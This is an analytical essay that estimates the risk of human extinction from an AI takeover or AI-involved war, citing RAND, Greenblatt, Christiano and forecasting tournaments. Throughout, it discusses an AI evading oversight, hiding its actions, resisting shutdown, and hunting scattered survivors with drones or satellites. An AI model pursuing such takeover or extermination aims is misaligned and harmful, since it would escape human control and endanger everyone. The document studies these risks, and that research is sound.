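Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four of RAND's conditions, perhaps without meaning to. Current systems are some way off. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that they could not cause humanity to lose control, Axios reported in September 2026. To do that, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. RAND's conditions also include access and concealment. But an AI could take control without meeting the other two, which are having human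 extinction as a goal and being able to survive without people.

States at war with each other would almost never aim to kill everyone, and the winners, being human, would still depend on other people. Two AI systems at war might have their own factories and power stations, but they would be targeting each other. An AI fighting humanity is the most likely to meet all four conditions, but even it could aim to win without aiming to kill everyone.

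### Why the last people are the hardest to kill

An attacker can kill people in cities by the million with one weapon. People in small, scattered groups take far more effort per person, and the attacker has to succeed against every group. If 1,000 communities have cut themselves off, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is

0.99^1000 ≈ 1 in 23,000

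On average, ten communities would survive. A second search with the same success rate would raise the chance of destroying them all to about 90 percent, and a third to 99.9 percent. But later searches would probably do worse, because the groups that escaped the first would be the best hidden.

To kill every survivor, an attacker would have to keep going long after it had destroyed organised society, which is why RAND put so much weight on whether an AI could survive without human help. Its researchers thought that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". A fast attack would kill the workers who run power stations, possibly before the AI had found anyone in the mountains. An AI with its own robots and power supply would not need those workers.

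Survivors would be in very different places. About 1,000 people spend each winter in Antarctica, where ships and most aircraft cannot reach them for months. Some would be on submarines, and a few peoples in the Amazon and the Indian Ocean avoid almost all contact with outsiders. Many of these groups could not last long, since Antarctic bases can grow very little food and submarines none. The people most likely to last would be farmers and fishers in remote places who already feed themselves.

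RAND also considered combined attacks. A disease would not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the places where survivors gathered. The strikes would kill more people, but they would do little against those the attacker could not find.

### Swarms of autonomous weapons

Small armed drones that find their own targets seem like a way to reach every survivor, because they could search for people one by one. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) examines whether swarms of them could kill at least a million people across several regions within a few years, and concludes that this is unlikely in the near future. Extinction would require about 8,000 times as many deaths as that one-million threshold.

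The price of drones is a smaller barrier than one might expect. Maas and colleagues cite the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who suggested that a small killer drone could cost as little as $100. If half of the drones failed and delivery doubled the price, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. At the same rate, killing 8 billion people would cost $3.2 trillion, roughly what the world's armed forces spend in a year.

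But this calculation assumes that the last person would be no harder to kill than the first. If each drone had a 50 percent chance of killing its target, and the attacker sent one at every living person in each round, 4 billion people would be alive after the first round and 2 billion after the second. Bringing the expected number of survivors below one would take 33 rounds and about 16 billion drones. About 7,600 people would be left after 20 rounds, and the remaining rounds would need only about 15,000 drones. Nearly all the drones would have been used on people who were easy to find, and by this stage each drone's chance of killing its target would be far below 50 percent.

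Maas and colleagues also doubted that anyone could build enough drones. A 2019 forecast put worldwide military purchases at about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next ten years, while civilian sales were about 5 million in 2020. The war in Ukraine has made the military forecast look far too low, since Ukraine alone said it built around 2 million drones in 2024. Most of these needed a human pilot and had a range of a few kilometres, and the number of people killed in the war was far smaller than the number of drones the two sides built. Aguirre's 50 percent success rate is very optimistic against an enemy who can take cover, jam signals and shoot back.

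Drone swarms also face physical limits. Insect-sized drones have too little power and carrying capacity for much beyond surveillance. Larger ones can carry more explosives, but then the supply of explosives becomes the limit. Someone also has to bring the drones within range of their targets. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate by the weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn that a swarm could do as much damage as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though not as much as most other nuclear weapons. The researcher Alexey Turchin thinks swarms could become a catastrophic risk if they became extremely cheap, defences fell behind, armed forces adopted them for large attacks, and more advanced AI took a long time to arrive. Even then, he expects them at worst to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a global war.

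These are good reasons to doubt that drones would kill everyone in a war between states, but they apply much less to a victor with a growing machine industry. If its factories started at 4 million drones a year and doubled their output every year, they would have built 16 billion within 12 years. The defeated would also have lost their air defences and their own factories, and swarms would be most dangerous to a defenceless population. Maas and colleagues mention the use of autonomous weapons in genocide as a case that needs more research.

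### Conquest first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on dangers to humanity's survival, thinks RAND made a basic mistake by asking how an AI could kill everyone directly. Conquerors seldom do that. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam on 14 May 1940. The group calculates that killing about 0.01 percent of the population was enough to force the surrender. Adding the roughly 2,300 Dutch soldiers who died in the five-day campaign raises the share to about 0.04 percent, which hardly weakens the argument.

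An AI could win in the same way, by showing its strength and destroying people's ability to resist. It could then kill the survivors by any method and at any speed, for example by ordering some people to kill others, as perpetrators of genocides have done with simple weapons. The Observatory also objects that RAND had no reason to assume an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, or that people could predict what something much cleverer than them would do.

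One reader of the reply pointed out that it gives no example of a method RAND had missed, and argued that even a very clever AI would have a limited set of tools. The same reader thought the Observatory was unfairly changing the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. That is a fair defence of RAND's choice of subject, but the Observatory's argument doesn't depend on a new weapon, because victory would make the old ones much more effective.

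Winning the war would give an AI most of what RAND said it would need to cause human extinction. It would control the factories and weapons, would no longer have to hide, and could take years to build machines that worked without people. It could search for survivors as many times as it liked. It could also release heat-trapping gases openly, and nobody would be able to close the plants producing them. The practical obstacles RAND emphasized mostly apply while people can still fight back.

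An occupier would lack only the aim of killing every survivor, and the German occupation of the Netherlands shows how much depends on that aim. After the Dutch surrender, the occupiers and their helpers murdered about 102,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the country, relying heavily on Dutch population registers and often on Dutch police. Control of the country made the killing much easier, but the occupiers' beliefs determined whom they killed, and most other Dutch people survived the occupation.

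The Netherlands also shows how people can escape a regime that controls the whole country. About 28,000 Jews went into hiding there, and around 16,000 of them survived the war. They depended on neighbours to feed and shelter them, and on Germany losing. If an AI had defeated everybody, no outside army would come to end the occupation, so people in hiding could not simply wait it out.

The Observatory notes that a victor in control would have billions of years. It would not need to hurry, but the extra time would not give it a reason to kill. If its aims never changed, it would either want everyone dead from the start or never want it, however long it had. Time would add to the danger only if the victor's aims or circumstances could change. Such a change could lead a victor that had spared people to kill them later, but it could not bring people back once everyone was dead.

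To kill every last survivor, a victor that didn't want the whole surface of the planet would also need a motive for killing people who were no threat and had almost nothing worth taking. Human victors would almost never want to kill all of humanity, themselves included, so the Observatory's reply is much more relevant to a victorious AI than to a victorious state.

### How small a population could recover

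If the victor stopped before killing everyone, or if nobody won, the species could continue only with enough survivors to have healthy children for many generations. Vermeer puts the minimum at a few thousand. Other estimates are mostly lower, and they differ partly because they measure different things.

The lowest estimates of how many survivors are needed concern survival for a limited time. The anthropologist Cameron Smith told Live Science that populations in the low hundreds can probably last for many centuries, and that many have. Inbreeding seems to be a serious danger only below that level. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, a study of why the Neanderthals died out, found that simulated populations starting with 50 people could die out at the levels of harm from inbreeding found in modern humans, while those starting with 100 or more were generally safe from inbreeding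 alone.

Higher estimates come from conservation biology. The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth* applies a rule from the International Union for Conservation of Nature to people. The rule uses a species' "effective" size, which measures how many individuals pass on genes and is usually much smaller than the number alive. An effective size of 50, or 250 to 500 people, is supposed to avoid harmful inbreeding. Keeping enough genetic variety to adapt to new conditions takes an effective size of 500, or 2,500 to 5,000 people. Vermeer's few thousand matches this stricter standard.

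Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul*, estimated how many people were needed to settle Sahul, the ancient continent that joined Australia and New Guinea. They used birth and death rates from hunter-gatherer societies and estimates of how many people the land could feed. They estimated that keeping the chance of dying out at about 10 percent or less required between 1,300 and 1,550 settlers. Those settlers already knew how to live by hunting and gathering, but most survivors of a modern war would not.

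Human ancestors may have once recovered from a very small population. A genetic study reported in Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest* estimated that they fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals, although other geneticists have questioned the result.

Meeting any of these estimates would not guarantee survival, because a group large enough to have healthy children may still be unable to feed them. The Norse settlements in Greenland had perhaps 2,500 people at their height, more than several of these estimates require, but disappeared in the fifteenth century as the climate cooled and trade declined. Some of the settlers may have left rather than died.

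### Recovery when nobody is hunting the survivors

Luisa Rodriguez (2020), who studied collapse for the Forethought Foundation, asked whether the survivors of catastrophes that killed 50, 90 and 99.99 percent of people would die out within about a generation. She thought this was exceedingly unlikely at 50 percent, very unlikely at 90 percent and fairly unlikely at 99.99 percent, even after a war with both nuclear and biological weapons.

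One of her reasons is that the survivors would have time to learn to farm, hunt and fish. With so few people left, even the scarcest supplies would last at least 50 years if they never spoiled. They would spoil, but she thinks food stocks and other goods could still keep people alive for more than a decade. Lacking these skills can be fatal, as it was for more than 100 members of John Franklin's Arctic expedition, who died in the 1840s because they didn't know how to hunt in a region where the Inuit lived well. But 1 to 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers, and some would probably be among the survivors.

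The survivors would also be scattered, so a single drought or epidemic would be unlikely to kill them all. Rodriguez made a simple calculation assuming each group survives or dies out independently of the others. The table extends it to smaller numbers of survivors, always in groups of 1,000.

| Survivors | Groups | Chance that all die out, if each group has a 90 percent chance of dying out | The same, if each has a 99 percent chance |
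|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 800 | practically zero | 1 in 3,100 |
| 80,000 | 80 | 1 in 4,600 | 45 percent |
| 8,000 | 8 | 43 percent | 92 percent |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. That range is well above the genetic minimum because small groups also have to survive bad harvests and epidemics. It also suggests that RAND's figure of a few thousand is too low for survivors of a catastrophe, even if it is about right for healthy people who can feed themselves.

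Groups too small to last on their own would need to find others. Rodriguez calculates that if 800,000 survivors lived in bands of about 10, each band would have to cross an area about the size of an English county to find another. They could signal with fires on high ground, and perhaps use old radios and cars. She worries that fear of infection might make groups avoid each other, but doubts that thousands of groups would all do so for a generation.

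She calls her work a first step and spent only about an hour on some of its questions. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* reaches a similarly hopeful view but warns that it could all be mistaken because there has been so little research.

Survivors would take much longer to rebuild an industrial society than to secure their own survival. *How long until recovery after collapse?* divides recovery into three stages, from foraging to early farming, then to a settled pre-industrial society, and then to industry, and stresses that any estimate of how long this would take is very rough. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so people would probably develop it again. Industry has developed from scratch only once, which makes its return harder to predict. *Identifying geographic hotspots* found 218 places with good conditions for recovery. The ten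 largest are in countries including Argentina, Australia, South Africa and Brazil, but also the United States, China and Russia. The study did not consider politics, and a war between great powers would leave some of these places in ruins.

A slow recovery would leave people exposed to another disaster. Rodriguez did not include a second disaster in her estimates, while RAND thought that the threat of one could leave even a population large enough to recover at high risk of extinction. Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* describes how this could happen without an enemy. If governments were cooling the planet artificially and a war or pandemic stopped them, the world could warm rapidly just when people were least able to cope. Most researchers study one catastrophe at a time, so little is known about such combinations.

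### Recovery under a victor

Part of Rodriguez's optimism comes from the idea that the survivors' groups would fail for different reasons and at different times. A victor hunting them would be a single danger common to them all. If *c* is the chance that it kills everyone, *f* is the chance that a group left alone dies out, and *n* is the number of groups, the chance of extinction is

c + (1 − c) × fⁿ

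If 80 groups each have an independent 90 percent chance of dying out naturally, the chance that all of them do is only about 1 in 4,600. A 10 percent chance that the victor kills everyone would raise the total risk to just over 10 percent, and it would stay at 10 percent even with 10,000 groups. Being scattered would still help if it made the groups harder to find, but extinction would no longer require many separate accidents.

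Much of what helps survivors recover would also reveal where they are. A victor with satellites could detect ploughed fields, as well as the signal fires and radios that Rodriguez expects groups to use. People might be safest from attack in small bands that avoided each other, but such bands are also the most likely to die out from inbreeding or a bad winter.

A victor might leave small bands of survivors alone and intervene only when they began to build factories or computers. This would prevent a rival from emerging without killing everyone, but the survivors would stay few. In Rodriguez's calculation, small groups only have to survive until they grow. A population kept at a few thousand would remain just as vulnerable to every later drought and epidemic. If it had a 1 percent chance of dying out each century, it would have about a 63 percent chance of dying out within 10,000 years.

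An indifferent victor would not hunt anyone, so people in places it had no use for might do well at first. But unlike a nuclear winter, which fades, a machine industry that kept expanding would take more from them every year, perhaps starting with the farmland, minerals and power sources they would need to rebuild. They could move to poorer land for a while, but they would eventually have nowhere left to go unless the expansion stopped or the victor decided to make room for them.

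## How the chances of survival are estimated

No AI has ever defeated humanity, so any estimate of people's chances of surviving such a defeat has to combine guesses. Most people who publish these estimates give only the final number. Ryan Greenblatt sets out the steps behind his in notes for Redwood Research, although he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

### How Greenblatt reaches 25 percent

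Greenblatt supposes that misaligned AI has already taken over, by war or otherwise, and considers three ways in which people could die.

| Cause | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25 percent | 15 percent |
| An active wish to kill people | 8 percent | 4 percent |
| The takeover itself | not given | 5 percent |

The 5 percent applies only to cases in which industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, and Greenblatt gives a total of about 25. Simple addition is slightly wrong, because it counts a future twice if two causes would each have killed everyone in it. If the causes are independent, the chance of extinction is one minus the chance of escaping all three:

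1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 22.5 percent

The three causes may not be independent, since an AI that wanted people dead would be unlikely to slow its factories to save them. If the cause given 4 percent occurred only in cases where one of the other two also did, the total would be about 19 percent.

In the 75 percent of cases without extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity that dies is then

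0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51 percent

Even with the lower figure of 22.5 percent for extinction, the average share of humanity that dies is about half. This is an average over very different futures, not a forecast that half of humanity will die. Everybody dies in about a quarter of those futures, and hardly anybody dies in some of the others.

Greenblatt doesn't show how he got the 35 percent, but it fits his other figures. He expects industrial expansion to kill about 14 percent of humanity on average, not counting the cases where it causes extinction. Dividing that by the 85 percent chance that expansion leaves survivors gives an average toll of 16 percent in those cases. The same method gives about 21 percent for the takeover and about 3 percent for deliberate killing. If these are independent, the combined toll is 1 − 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 36 percent. His arithmetic is sound, so the reliability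 of the estimate depends on his initial guesses.

### How much depends on slight concern

The largest part of the total is the 15 percent from industrial expansion, and it depends mainly on whether the AI has a slight concern for people. Greenblatt thinks this is about 85 percent likely, because of what training may leave behind and because others might reward the AI for sparing people. He allows a 20 percent chance that slight concern would not be enough, for example because the AI is impatient or racing a rival. The chance that the concern exists and is enough is therefore

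0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent

He rounds this to 70 percent, then raises it for two reasons. There is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AI cares much more than slightly, which would overcome some of the obstacles, and some AI systems may not want to expand rapidly. That leaves a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity. He thinks it would kill everyone in about three fifths of those cases, but gives no calculation for this.

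A commenter who accepted the outline of the argument put the chance that the AI would care about people even a little at 10 to 15 percent at most. The commenter gave only about 1 percent to concern left over from training, reasoning that an AI trained well enough to have it would probably not have taken over. Like a similar argument from Yudkowsky and Soares, this reasoning is stronger evidence against an AI letting people flourish than against it merely keeping some alive.

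If slight concern is 12.5 percent likely and is enough to save people four times in five, it saves them in only 10 percent of cases. The table shows how this affects the total risk of extinction, using Greenblatt's figures for the other two causes and leaving out his upward adjustments. The middle row uses 50 percent, the lowest chance of slight concern that Christiano could see when he discussed it under *But why would the AI kill us?*.

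| Chance of slight concern | Chance that it exists and is enough | Extinction, if expansion kills everyone in 60 percent of the other cases | Extinction, if it kills everyone in all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 percent | 68 percent | 26 percent | 38 percent |
| 50 percent | 40 percent | 42 percent | 64 percent |
| 12.5 percent | 10 percent | 58 percent | 91 percent |

Two people who agree about nearly everything else can therefore put the risk at a quarter or at nine tenths.

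### Christiano's figures and Greenblatt's earlier ones

Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have roughly a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. In 2023 he also put the chance of a takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11 percent. He put another 9 percent on most humans dying for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism, soon after powerful AI arrives. This is one of the few published guesses that allow for war separately from a takeover, though the death of "most" humans could leave almost 4 billion people alive. Christiano warned that he might say 33 percent one day and 66 the next, and told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure.

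Greenblatt's own estimate has shifted similarly. In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a 50 percent chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone, which makes the chance of extinction after a takeover 33 percent. A reader asked why the first number was so high when Greenblatt had argued that AI systems might be slightly kind or might spare people as part of a trade. Greenblatt replied that after a bit more thought he felt closer to a third. He later lowered that number again, to perhaps 20 percent, without adding a new argument.

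If the two-thirds still held, 20 percent would imply about a 13 percent chance of extinction. His 2025 estimate of 25 percent is nearly twice that. It is also higher than the 20 percent he had given for the deaths of more than 99 percent of people, an outcome that includes extinction. Part of the increase may come from his broader definition of death, which includes people whom an AI has drastically altered. But his estimates have gone from 33 percent to about 13 and back up to 25, without any takeover in between to provide evidence.

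### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on one person's guess by having many people argue with each other. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts over several months. The institute and Rose Hadshar later summarised the results on AI.

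| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years | 2.13 percent | 12 percent |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38 percent | 3 percent |

These estimates are medians, and they account for the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI by 2100. Some of the participants later took another survey, in which they were told to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs to 6 percent.

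Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough idea of how often the forecasters expected a catastrophe to lead to extinction. For AI, it is about one time in six for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters gave 4 percent for a catastrophe and 0.074 percent for extinction, or about one in 54. They thought AI was less likely than nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity, but much more likely to cause extinction if it did.

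Many of the teams expected survivors because killing the last few thousand people would take a lot of effort. One pointed to the 2 million people living in the Sahara and to roughly 10,000 who avoid contact with the outside world. Another thought that only some humans would be an AI's rivals, and that it would have no more reason to exterminate remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons. Some teams expected armed forces to attack an AI while it was still trying to gain control of mines and factories.

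*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the AI risk website AISafety.info, responds to the argument that people in remote places would survive. It accepts that an AI might not bother to hunt them, but says its industrial expansion would probably kill them anyway. The teams' reasons for expecting survivors are stronger if the war ends before this expansion or if no AI takes control.

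It is hard to know how much to trust the tournament's estimates. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Those who did this well tended to give lower risks, but they may only have been good at guessing the opinions of a small community. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 short-term questions and found that participants had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. This is a reason to doubt the participants' dates for advanced AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they were wrong about what such an AI would do.

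*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute had people worried about AI debate with sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Their discussions narrowed the gap by only about one percentage point. The groups disagreed far less about the next thousand years, over which the worried group gave a 40 percent chance of severe harm from AI, including large falls in population, and the sceptics gave 30 percent.

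*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work by that year. The second case is much closer to the wars discussed here, because only AI of that kind could fight humanity or run an economy without humans.

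The survey did not ask about extinction. If between a sixth and a quarter of such catastrophes killed everyone, as the 2022 ratios suggest, the 10 percent estimate for catastrophe would imply about 2 percent for extinction. This figure is rough because it combines answers from two groups of people surveyed four years apart.

The survey also shows how hard it is to separate AI from war. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every possible disaster that they could barely imagine one without it. Others treated the older dangers as largely separate. The first group might therefore count a nuclear war fought with the help of AI planners as an AI catastrophe, while the second might not.

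### The dispute of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) reports that Hubinger considers the current risk low.

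Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Critics accused the company of frightening people to raise its value before going public, or to bring in regulation that would suit the largest firms. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who responded in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, was more shocked by the replies from current staff than by the resignation.

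A commercial motive could explain why a company might tolerate such statements, but it doesn't explain the belief well, because researchers with nothing to gain from Anthropic's shares have said similar things for years. A sincere forecast can still be wrong, though, and Hubinger's post gave no steps that anyone could check.

If a takeover leads to extinction a quarter of the time, as Greenblatt's figures suggest, then Hubinger's 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade implies a 40 percent chance of takeover in that decade, unless some of the risk comes from people using AI as a weapon. If every takeover kills everyone, the implied chance of takeover is only 10 percent. People can therefore give the same extinction estimate while holding very different beliefs about how likely a takeover is.

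Other statements in the dispute were about different outcomes. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, warned of a meaningful risk of losing control in the very near term. He warned that "most people could die", which means mass death but not necessarily extinction, and gave no new number for this risk.

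### What the figures measure

These estimates cover different outcomes and have different starting points, but people often compare them as if they described one event.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 25 percent | Every human dead within 300 years | AI has taken over |
| Christiano | 50 percent | Billions of deaths | AI has taken over |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3 percent | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | None |
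| Experts in the 2026 survey | 10 percent | More than 10 percent of people die within five years, before 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | more than 10 percent | Every human dead within ten years | None |

The best-known figures are vaguer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could describe many different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has given 10 to 20 percent, but according to Axios he told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess. RAND's researchers were also sceptical of these percentages.

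A low threshold for "catastrophe" can make extinction sound more likely than forecasters think it is. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which need not kill anyone. A question that Tamay wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus used a much higher threshold, a population decline of at least 95 percent, which could still leave 400 million people alive. Forecasters there once gave a 65 percent chance of a decline that large if an AI catastrophe occurred.

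The wording of a question can matter as much as the threshold. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was 5 percent for AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10 percent when the question specified that humans had lost control of the AI, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. But loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to happen that way than by all routes combined. In a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equally bad, depending on the question's wording.

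Even the method of averaging can change the result. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, collected six estimates of an AI disaster over roughly the next decade, which ranged from 1 to 40 percent. The group's average was 9.7 percent. An ordinary average of the same six numbers is 17 percent, because the highest estimates affect it more.

The deeper difficulty is that a war involving advanced AI has never happened, so researchers can't estimate its risk from humanity's record of survival. They can do this for natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, because humans and their ancestors have lived with them for so long. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on that record, that the probability of extinction from such dangers is below one in 870,000 a year. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that interacting dangers are also hard to quantify, and a war involving advanced AI would combine several.

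Comparisons with other events don't settle the estimate. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used humanity's effect on other species to estimate what a more intelligent newcomer might do. Possible measures included the share of land that people use and the decline of wildlife. The estimates ranged from less than one in ten billion to 50 percent, depending on the measure. Their ordinary average was about 6 percent, while another standard average was 0.014 percent, more than 400 times lower.

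### A formula for extinction through war

None of the main figures is conditional on war. A proper estimate would treat each kind of war separately and then ask how it ends:

P(extinction through war) = sum of P(war) × P(outcome | war) × P(extinction | war and outcome)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The sum covers wars between states, wars between humans and AI, and wars between AI systems. In each case people, AI or nobody may end up in control. Each war is classified by how it started, so that none is counted twice. If two states fight and their own AI systems seize power from both, that is a war between states with AI as the victor.

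| Term | Nearest published figure | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| War between states using advanced AI | 15 percent for a world war within about a decade, from Samotsvety | Doesn't specify what AI does in the war |
| War between humans and AI | 22 percent for a takeover, from Christiano | Includes takeovers without a war and leaves out wars that people win |
| War between AI systems | None | Christiano calls it the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover, but gives no number |
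| Each outcome, given each kind of war | None | |
| Extinction, given that AI wins | 25 percent, from Greenblatt | Covers bloodless takeovers as well as wars |
| Extinction, given that people win | None | |
| Extinction, given that nobody wins | About 2 percent of nuclear catastrophes, from the 2022 tournament | Ratio of two medians, and not limited to wars without a winner |

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an older attempt, comes fairly close to this structure. It estimates a 26 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe and splits that figure by cause and by whether humanity could recover. Loss of control accounts for about 9 percentage points, nearly two thirds of which is unrecoverable. All other causes account for 17 points, about a third of which is unrecoverable. But these other causes include dangers besides war, and a catastrophe can be unrecoverable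 even if some people survive.

Invented numbers show which of the missing terms matter most. Suppose a war between AI-armed states is 30 percent likely, and 95 percent of such wars end without AI in control. If one in 1,000 of those causes extinction, they contribute

0.30 × 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.03 percent

In the other 5 percent, AI ends up in control. With Greenblatt's 25 percent for extinction, they contribute

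0.30 × 0.05 × 0.25 ≈ 0.4 percent

On these numbers, the rare wars in which states lose control of their AI account for about 13 times as much extinction risk as all other wars combined. If a war between humans and AI were 10 percent likely and the AI had a 50 percent chance of winning, it would add another 1.25 percentage points to the risk.

Greenblatt's 25 percent may also be too low for wars. He expects weaker AI to kill more people, and an AI that has to fight a long war is presumably weaker than one that can take power without fighting. A better estimate would mainly require two numbers that nobody has published: how often a war would leave AI in control, and how much more dangerous such a victory would be than a peaceful takeover.
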